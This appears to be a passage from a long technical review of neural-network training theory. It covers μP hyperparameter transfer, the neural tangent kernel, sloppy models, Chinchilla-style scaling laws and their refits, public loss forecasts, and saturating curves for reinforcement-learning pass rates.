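In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters. The depth limit for training was again 6ξ. At the critical point, they trained 10,000-layer networks without the usual aids for deep networks, such as shortcuts around layers.

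The right variance was not enough for this, because it controls only the average change in the signal's size, and individual parts can still grow or shrink. If every layer multiplies the squared size of one part by 1.1 and of another by 0.9, the average factor is 1, but after 100 layers the first has grown about 14,000-fold and the second has almost vanished. Xiao and colleagues avoided this with orthogonal weights, which preserve the size of every part. Their first version fit the training images perfectly but did worse on new images as depth increased, and a modified version fixed that.

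Engineers now usually rely on shortcut connections and normalization layers, so the 10,000-layer network is mostly of historical interest. But it is still a rare case in which calculations on an untrained network predicted whether training would work.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Training a network also requires choosing a learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too low wastes computing power, and one that is too high can make the loss rise sharply. The best rate usually changes with the size of the network. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a small image network from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. Searching for the best rate takes many training runs, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

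Maximal update parametrization (μP) rescales the initial weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same at every width. Researchers training a network control the system, so they can choose units in which this setting barely changes. Those who measured β in groups of agents could only record how it changed with group size.

For example, the sum of n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by c, has a typical size of c√n. If a task goes best when that size is 1, the best c is 1/√n, which changes with n. If we write c as α/√n, the best α is 1 for every n.

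In a network, the correct scaling depends on whether the n terms in a neuron's sum cancel. Initial weights are random, so many terms cancel and the sum grows only as √n. But training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the changes line up with the inputs and their combined effect grows as n. Hidden layers, the ones between input and output, therefore need a learning rate proportional to 1/n. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token and involves no such sum, so its learning rate can stay the same as n grows.

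For a network 16 times as wide, trained with the common optimizer Adam, the rules are:

| Part of the network | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | same | same | same | same |
| Hidden layers | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | same | ÷ 16 |
| Output layer | ÷ 16 | ÷ 256 | same | ÷ 16 |

μP also divides the dot products in attention by the length of the vectors, not by its square root.

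Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the resulting settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. The μP model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and was about as good overall as the published GPT-3 model of twice its size. The comparison with the rerun is imperfect because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic after repeatedly diverging without it. The μP model also did worse than the rerun on one of the published tests, LAMBADA with several examples in the prompt (74.7 against 77.1 percent).

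Another experiment, with a better baseline, gave direct tuning and μP the same computing budget to tune a translation model with 40 million parameters. The budget covered five trials on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for μP. Training diverged when the small model's settings were copied without μP, as it also did with BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. With μP, settings from a 13-million-parameter model reduced BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, and tuning took as much compute as one full training run.

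### Why the best learning rate settles early

Yang and colleagues found it puzzling that a learning rate tuned on a small model also worked on a large one. For this to be useful, the small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate no longer changes with width, but its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no need for the large model.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, turned this into a condition. Suppose that at width n, the loss is above its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to n^(−α), and the best learning rate is off by an amount proportional to n^(−β). (These exponents are unrelated to the α above and the majority force.) Near its lowest point, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so a small error in the rate costs an amount proportional to its square, n^(−2β).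 Tuning a small model beats tuning the large one directly, for a large enough budget, if

$$2\beta > \alpha$$

If both exponents are 0.5, a network four times as wide has half the excess loss but only a quarter of the penalty for a wrong learning rate.

μP doesn't guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network to decide whether a point lies inside a ball, a task that needs a great many neurons. The best learning rate kept drifting, with 2β about equal to α, so tuning a small network brought no advantage. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) established that the best rate does converge in deep linear networks, but convergence can be too slow to be useful.

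In small Llama-style language models, the best learning rate at width 128 was essentially the best at 2,048. To explain this, Ghosh and colleagues took the directions in which each weight matrix moved and ranked them by their effect on the loss. The top 60 accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions helped more in wider networks but had little effect on the best learning rate. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the improvement was spread over more directions and the best rate transferred noticeably less well across widths. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is qualitative, but it suggests that the learning rate transfers when a few directions account for most of the improvement.

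### Depth, weight decay and long training

μP is a theory of width, and depth causes trouble. On image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found good transfer at the depth of the small model but not to a much deeper one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each block adds its output to a running total, so twice as many blocks make twice as many contributions. The remedy is to shrink each contribution, by a factor between √2 and 2 when the depth doubles. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, reported that transfer got worse with √2, whereas Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that both ends of the range work. The version that Dey and colleagues recommend saved 12 to 34 percent of computing power compared with earlier methods.

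Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, raises doubts about the theory behind μP. Yang and colleagues had listed it among the settings that μP does not transfer. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured whether weight changes line up with the inputs, as μP assumes. In language models, the changes lined up only briefly at the start of training. Each step averages over about a million tokens, far more than the few thousand neurons in a layer, so for any one token, the changes made for all the others outweigh its own.

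After early training, wide and narrow networks need weight changes of the same relative size. With weight decay λ and learning rate η, the relative size of the changes settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). If μP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, the changes are a quarter of the size they should be. Multiplying λ by 16 corrects this, and the learning rate then transfers well. So μP's smaller learning rate matters mainly early on, as a gentle warmup. Kosson and colleagues could sometimes replace it with an explicit warmup that raises the learning rate exponentially.

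Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tried all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard scheme. Almost all of the benefit came from μP's higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Their standard scheme already divided every learning rate by the width and raised weight decay to match, so they showed that the embedding layer should not have the lower rate. Their findings and those of Kosson and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to give different explanations, because Kosson and colleagues asked whether hidden layers need the lower rate.

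Longer training also changes the best learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, while *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses the cube root. For a run 100 times as long, the first rule divides the rate by 10 and the second by 4.6. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues for transferring an effective learning rate that also depends on weight decay, so two rules for the learning rate alone may disagree because their weight decay differs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate transferred almost perfectly when they kept the number of steps fixed and used more text in each, although they expect this to fail for very large batches. The theory is less developed for longer training because, as *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing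 Training Horizons* (2026) explains, the limit changes with the length of training.

In practice, the best learning rate can differ little between models of different sizes. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compared language models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, each trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The best learning rate fell slightly during training, but at each stage it was nearly the same for both models.

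Settings tuned on a small model can also transfer to a larger one but help less there. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for 13 types of component in a model with 50 million parameters. With one shared group of settings, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. When they transferred the separate settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 16 times as much text, the shared group needed only 1.32 times as much training. They don't know whether the transfer was imperfect or separate settings matter less in large models.

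### The neural tangent kernel and the spin glass

Infinite width does not always lead to a useful theory. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler described a different limit, in which each weight moves so little that the network's output f changes almost in a straight line:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f_0(x)}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i$$

Here f₀ is the untrained network and Δw_i is the change in weight i. Everything about training then follows from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another:

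$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f_0(x)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f_0(x')}{\partial w_i}$$

With a squared-error loss, the errors on the training data split into independent parts, each of which decays exponentially at a rate set by an eigenvalue of K. One can therefore calculate the whole course of training from the untrained network.

The drawback is that the network learns no features. Its hidden neurons respond to an input the same way before and after training, and training changes only how the network combines their responses. In a language model, word vectors would stay close to their random starting values. Yang and colleagues note that dividing every learning rate in a standard network by the width leads to this kind of limit, and that the best settings then don't transfer.

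The kernel still describes "lazy" networks, whose weights barely move from their starting values during training, and it also helps diagnose real networks. Dey and colleagues found that under some schemes the best learning rate stays the same as depth increases, even though the layers remain lazy. A stable learning rate therefore doesn't prove that a deeper model makes good use of its extra layers.

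The spin-glass model describes the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. A spin glass is a magnet with random couplings between its spins, some favoring agreement and others disagreement. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, showed that under certain assumptions the loss surface of a ReLU network matches the energy surface of a spin glass, with weights in place of spins. In a large spin glass of this kind, nearly all local minima (points where any small step raises the energy) are almost as low as the lowest one. That would explain why training seldom gets stuck at a poor solution.

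The derivation linking ReLU networks to spin glasses assumes that whether a neuron is active is independent of the input, but in a real network the input determines it. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) extended the calculation beyond ReLU in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, but they describe the assumptions behind the original link as "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin-glass surfaces as a "tractable playground" for studying how training moves through many dimensions, without deriving an explicit link to neural networks. The spin-glass model offers a plausible reason why bad minima may be rare, but it does not forecast how a particular network will behave.

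### Why a few variables can be enough

μP works although a network has millions of weights, and similar simplifications succeed throughout science. One explanation is that many models are "sloppy", meaning their predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

The quantity e^(−at) + e^(−bt) has two parts that decay at rates a and b. If both rates are 1, the quantity is 0.736 at t = 1. Raising both rates to 1.2 lowers it by 18 percent. Raising one to 1.2 and lowering the other to 0.8 changes it by only 2 percent, although each rate moves just as far. The combination a + b is called "stiff" because the quantity is sensitive to it, and the difference a − b is called "sloppy" because the quantity barely responds to it. Someone who measures the quantity at t = 1 can predict similar cases well without learning a and b separately.

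*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes the same pattern in many fields and a method for simplifying sloppy models. In physics, stiff combinations correspond to the quantities that still matter at large scales, as Machta and colleagues found for the Ising model. Their other example is diffusion, where the many details of how a particle hops matter little after enough hops, leaving a large-scale quantity such as the diffusion constant. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews this connection.

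Training appears to have a similar structure. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compared networks by the probabilities they gave to each label for each image. With 100,000 images and ten labels, that takes 900,000 numbers per network. The networks differed in architecture, size, optimizer and starting weights, but throughout training their predictions stayed close to the same surface, which had only a few dimensions.

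The networks can fit their training data perfectly, so inflexibility doesn't explain this. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes it to the task, using linear models simple enough to solve exactly. If so, the number of variables a forecaster needs depends on the data as well as the network, and another task may need more. That would be consistent with the failure of transfer in the ball experiment, which also used μP. Knowing that networks share a surface also doesn't tell a forecaster how fast a given network will move along it, so it isn't enough to forecast a training run.

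Sloppiness makes prediction easier but explanation harder. *Simulating is not always understanding* recommends addressing this by systematically comparing a system with simpler versions of itself. Kalra and Barkeshli made this kind of comparison with the 16 variants they trained. Engineers had used μP successfully for years before such tests showed that one of its four changes accounted for most of its benefit.

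## Scaling laws for loss

With μP, developers can find the learning rate for a large model by tuning a small one. They still have to decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on, and for this they usually rely on a scaling law, the most widely used reduced model in AI. A language model may have hundreds of billions of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and be trained on trillions of tokens, but the standard law forecasts its final loss with only five fitted constants.

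### The loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 language models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent.

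E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a budget of C operations allows any N and D with C = 6ND. A larger model must therefore make do with less text. To find the best compromise, replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative of L with respect to N to zero. The result is

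$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

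If α and β are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of the budget.

With the best split of computing power C between model size and training data, the loss is E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β), so a forecast needs only the three constants E, k and γ. If α and β are near 0.35, γ is about 0.18, and halving the part of the loss above E takes about 50 times as much computing power.

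### How a good fit misled developers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their fits implied that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as only C^0.27. They recommended training very large models on relatively little data and stopping well before the loss levels off.

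Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. Taking the lowest loss any run reached for each amount of computing power gave 0.50. Training models of many sizes at nine fixed computing budgets and finding the best size for each gave 0.49. Fitting the formula gave 0.46.

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 has a larger effect as the computing budget grows. For ten times the computing power, the first exponent implies a model 5.4 times as large and the second a model 3.2 times as large. For a thousand times the computing power, the first implies a model 155 times as large trained on 6.5 times as much data, while the second implies increasing both by a factor of 32.

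Developers mostly put their growing budgets into size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

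Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on about four times as much text. They had predicted that this would be a better use of Gopher's training compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam, more than 7 points above Gopher, and also took less compute to run.

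The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all runs and took some losses from the middle of a run, before the rate had fallen. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. Short training runs therefore looked worse than they were, which made data seem to matter less as budgets grew.

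Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a larger cause in how the two studies counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters of the embedding layer, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Pearce and Song fitted the relation between the total N and the count without embeddings, n, as

$$N = n + 47{,}491\,n^{1/3}$$

By this formula, embeddings make up 83 percent of a model's parameters at n = 1 million, about half at n = 10 million and less than 5 percent at n = 1 billion. A count that omits them therefore overstates how fast models grow. From n = 1 million to n = 1 billion, the count rises 1,000-fold, but the actual size rises only about 180-fold.

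Whether embedding parameters are counted hardly matters for large models, but many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million parameters. Pearce and Song simulated that study with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, leaving out the embeddings and using model sizes from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants they used. They then trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

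In their experiments, the schedule had little effect. Switching from the earlier study's schedule to the later one's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. But these models had at most 4.6 million parameters and a context length of 16 tokens, so this is weak evidence about schedules for large models. The case for the counting error is stronger because the simulation reproduces the earlier study's exponent from the later study's formula.

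The relation between n and the budget is not a power law at small sizes. A straight line on a logarithmic plot approximated it well locally, but the relation's slope changed at the larger scales where developers used the line.

Kaplan and colleagues also left out the floor E when they related loss to computing power, which distorts long extrapolations. With the corrected constants in the table below, the best loss is 2.63 at 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations and 2.17 at a hundred times as many. A power law without a floor, fitted to these two points, predicts a loss of 1.80 after another hundredfold increase in operations, while the formula with the floor predicts 1.97. No model of any size could reach 1.80, because E is 1.82.

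### An error in the corrected law

The third estimate of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.46, had a problem of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate it without access to the original data. They extracted 240 runs from a chart in the paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot, and refitted the formula:

| Constant | Original fit | Refit, with standard error |
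|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 ± 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 ± 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 ± 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 ± 0.02 |
| Best model for Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

(The last row applies the formula for the best split to 5.76 × 10²³ operations.)

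Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply a ratio of about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

One cause was that the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. The same fault made the reported uncertainty too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

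B differs fivefold between the two fits, but changes in B, β and E can largely offset one another, as in the sloppy models of the previous section. At 10 billion tokens, E plus the data term is 2.27 with one set of constants and 2.28 with the other. At 10 trillion tokens, far beyond the range of the data, it is 1.77 with the original constants and 1.85 with the refit. Two fits that nearly agree on existing runs can therefore lead to different choices for the next run.

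*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that its main recommendation still held.

The refit also gives a rough estimate of how inefficient the earlier advice was. Limited size accounts for 0.05 of Gopher's loss and limited data for 0.13, while each accounts for about 0.08 of Chinchilla's. A balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the computing power.

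### Forecasts of larger runs

The best-known demonstration came in 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Outsiders could not check the forecast in advance.

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registers its forecasts before training. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi series, the team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens to within 0.2 percent. The fit used 300 times less computing power than that training run.

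Marin's later models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that two of them, with 129 and 67 billion parameters, came within 1 percent of their loss targets. A third, with 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast of this model's score on Paloma, a standard test of text prediction, made from runs 300 times smaller. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that the run was following its predictions in early September.

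This last forecast is a weaker test than Delphi's. Open Athena presented it as a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model, and they did change the data mixture during training. A result better than the forecast would not count against the scaling law.

Whether a 1 percent error is small depends on what the forecast is for. At Chinchilla's budget, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.97, only 0.16 of which is above E. An error of 1 percent of the total loss is an eighth of that 0.16, equivalent to about a factor of two in computing power. An error of 0.2 percent is equivalent to a difference of roughly 15 percent in computing power. A baseline that predicts no improvement over a run 300 times smaller would be wrong by about 14 percent, so Marin's forecasts are much more accurate than that. But a forecast with a 1 percent error isn't accurate enough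 for choosing reliably between two training methods when one is only 1.5 times as efficient as the other.

The uncertainty also grows the further a forecast extrapolates. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. If γ is off by 0.01, the predicted part of the loss above E is off by about 6 percent at 300 times the fitted budget and 10 percent at 10,000 times.

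The choice of small runs matters as much as their number. Suppose a developer trains every small model on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, and α and β are both 0.35. The formula then reduces to

$$L = E + \frac{A + 0.35\,B}{N^{0.35}}$$

Any A and B with the same value of A + 0.35B fit equally well, so the runs don't determine the loss at other ratios. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits to runs with a single ratio explained an average of 78 percent of the variation at other ratios. An older formula from Kaplan and colleagues explained only 50 percent.

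*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omit details needed to replicate their conclusions. Its experiments showed that ordinary choices about which runs to include and how to fit the curve can change the result considerably.

### One shape for every training curve

Scaling laws usually forecast a model's final loss, but the whole loss curve can be predictable too. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compared models of different sizes, each trained with the best split of its computing budget between model size and training data. It rescaled each loss curve so that compute and loss both ended at 1, and the curves then fell onto a single curve. When the learning rate decayed during training, the rescaled curves for different model sizes varied less than those from repeated runs of the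 same model with different random starts.

The loss formula helps to explain this. Let x be the fraction of training completed, so that the model has seen xD tokens. At the best split, the data term at the end of training is α/β times the size term. Dividing the loss above E by its final value then gives

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\beta + \alpha\,x^{-\beta}}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Neither N nor D appears in the result, so with the refitted constants, every model's loss above E is 64 percent higher than its final value after a tenth of the training and 14 percent higher halfway through. The formula describes finished runs, so this simple version ignores the learning rate schedule. The paper adds a model of the random noise in training, which accurately predicted the loss curves for several schedules.

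The collapse can also help developers diagnose problems, because it breaks down when they scale settings such as the learning rate badly. If a large run departs from the common curve early in training, one of its settings may be poor, and developers can find this out before the run ends.

### Two theories of the exponent

The exponents so far all come from fits, but one family of theories derives them from the structure of the data. Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, argues that natural text and images vary along many independent directions whose importance, ranked from highest to lowest, falls as a power law. A network learns the most important directions first.

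Suppose the k-th direction contributes an amount proportional to k^−(1+s) to the loss until the network learns it. After the first K directions, the remaining loss is

$$\sum_{k>K} k^{-(1+s)} \approx \frac{K^{-s}}{s}$$

If K grows in proportion to the number of parameters, α equals s. In this theory, the data determine how steeply the curve falls, and the architecture affects its height.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts instead from the limited number of dimensions in a network's representations. A language model represents features of text as directions in a vector space. It stores many more features than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions must overlap, and this causes errors. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so doubling d halves it. Under strong superposition,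 the loss from these errors is inversely proportional to d for a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open models, whose losses matched the theory quantitatively.

If loss is proportional to 1/d, where d is the network's width, α can be predicted without fitting any parameters. When depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count N grows as d³, so loss is proportional to N^−1/3. The predicted α of 0.333 is within one standard error of the refitted 0.348. However, the measured value was already known, and the prediction depends on how depth scales with width. If only the width grows, N grows as d² and α should be 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues found that width and depth have little separate effect over a wide range, which a theory based on width alone does not easily explain.

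Neither theory can yet replace the small training runs. The data theory could in principle predict α from a measured s, but s depends on how one turns text into numbers, and the link between K and N is a further assumption. The superposition theory gives α but not β, and a developer needs both to split a budget. Researchers could test the theories against each other by training the same architecture on datasets with different values of s. The data theory predicts that the exponents would differ, while strong superposition predicts that they would be nearly the same.

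### What breaks a power law

Developers who run short of text need a different scaling law, because the standard formula counts a token the same whether the model reads it for the first time or the fortieth. The formula also implies that a larger model always does better on the same data, but a large network can memorize a small dataset and get worse at predicting new text.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to account for repeated data. The formula was fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then used to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, trained on up to 64 passes through the data. The typical error was about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent on the fitted runs. This error is many times larger than Marin's, and the largest model is still small, though the paper describes the result as a clean transfer. *InfoLaw* (2026),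 which also accounts for text quality, was more accurate, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent for unseen data mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Changing the data can change the constants even when no data is repeated. Marin's 67-billion-parameter model trained on more code than its predecessor. This lowered its loss because code is easier to predict, so Dial warns against comparing the two models' losses directly. The best number of tokens per parameter can also change, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which it was lower for higher-quality data.

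An old curve can predict too high a loss for models that use new architectures or training methods. Hall puts the gain from Marin's switch to a mixture of experts at 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times on the actual hardware. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* claims much larger gains, including a 127-fold advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro on held-out mathematics problems. That comparison covers only mathematics, so part of the advantage could come from a training mixture with more mathematics.

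If a new method only lowers the curve, as the data theory suggests, a few small runs are enough to refit it. But the old exponent no longer applies if the method also changes the slope, as can happen with methods like those in the first section whose curves crossed. Marin's team stayed close to its earlier architectures because it could not have used the evidence from previous runs after a larger change. Even so, its preparatory runs revealed problems that no loss formula accounts for. For example, without a penalty on very large outputs, the loss rose sharply when training continued far beyond the usual number of tokens.

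The curve can also bend without any change in method. *Broken neural scaling laws* replaces the single power law with several, joined smoothly, so the line on a logarithmic plot can change slope. Each bend adds three parameters, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. The formula fits many tasks that a single power law cannot, including arithmetic, where performance may barely improve at first and then rise quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own data, with the best model size growing more slowly at high compute budgets than a straight line implied. Even their exponent may therefore lead developers to train models that are too large. A developer can fit a bend once the small runs have begun to show it, but if all the runs fall well before it, the developer can't tell from them whether the curve will bend or in which direction.

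## Reinforcement learning: performance curves and the spread of traits

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Developers apply RL after pretraining, the stage whose loss follows the power laws of the previous section, and RL's share of the computing budget has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by December 2026 RL on balance used more computing power than pretraining, with about a million training environments.

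### Why performance levels off

RL researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which can't exceed 100 percent. The training signal also tends to run out. In the method that Khatri and colleagues started from, the model tries each problem 16 times, and each attempt is weighted by how far its score is above or below the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before rescaling. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time fails all 16 attempts in 85 percent of cases. Problems that the model has mastered and problems far beyond its ability therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

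Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate R with a saturating curve, which they found more stable than a power law:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute used for RL so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, where the run has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, the run has made 80 percent of its gain at twice the midpoint and 94 percent at four times.

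Late in training, the remaining gap to the ceiling is approximately

$$A - R_C \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C_{mid}}{C}\right)^{B}$$

This is also a power law, with the ceiling A in place of the loss floor E, but it is steep. At B = 2, halving the gap to A takes about 1.4 times as much compute, whereas halving the part of the pretraining loss above E takes about 50 times as much. The exponents aren't directly comparable, because pass rates and losses are different quantities. Still, an RL run that has passed its midpoint soon has little left to gain unless something raises the ceiling.

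### How well the curve predicted longer runs

The largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run closely followed the extrapolation. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extrapolated successfully to 45,000. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training.

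Most of these forecasts only double the fitted range, compared with a factor of 300 for Marin's forecasts of loss. They also continue a run that is already under way, which is easier than forecasting a new one. The difficulty of forecasting a doubling depends on where it starts. Suppose B is 2 and the total gain is 40 percentage points. Doubling the compute from the midpoint adds 12 points, but doubling it from four times the midpoint adds less than 2. In the second case, predicting no change would be nearly as accurate as using the fitted curve.

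Khatri and colleagues also normally left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits, which were more stable without them. The forecasts are for new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, improved along with the validation score in the largest runs. With small batches (few problems per training step), however, the AIME results stagnated while the validation score kept rising, so the fitted curve alone would not have revealed the stagnation.

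### What moves the ceiling

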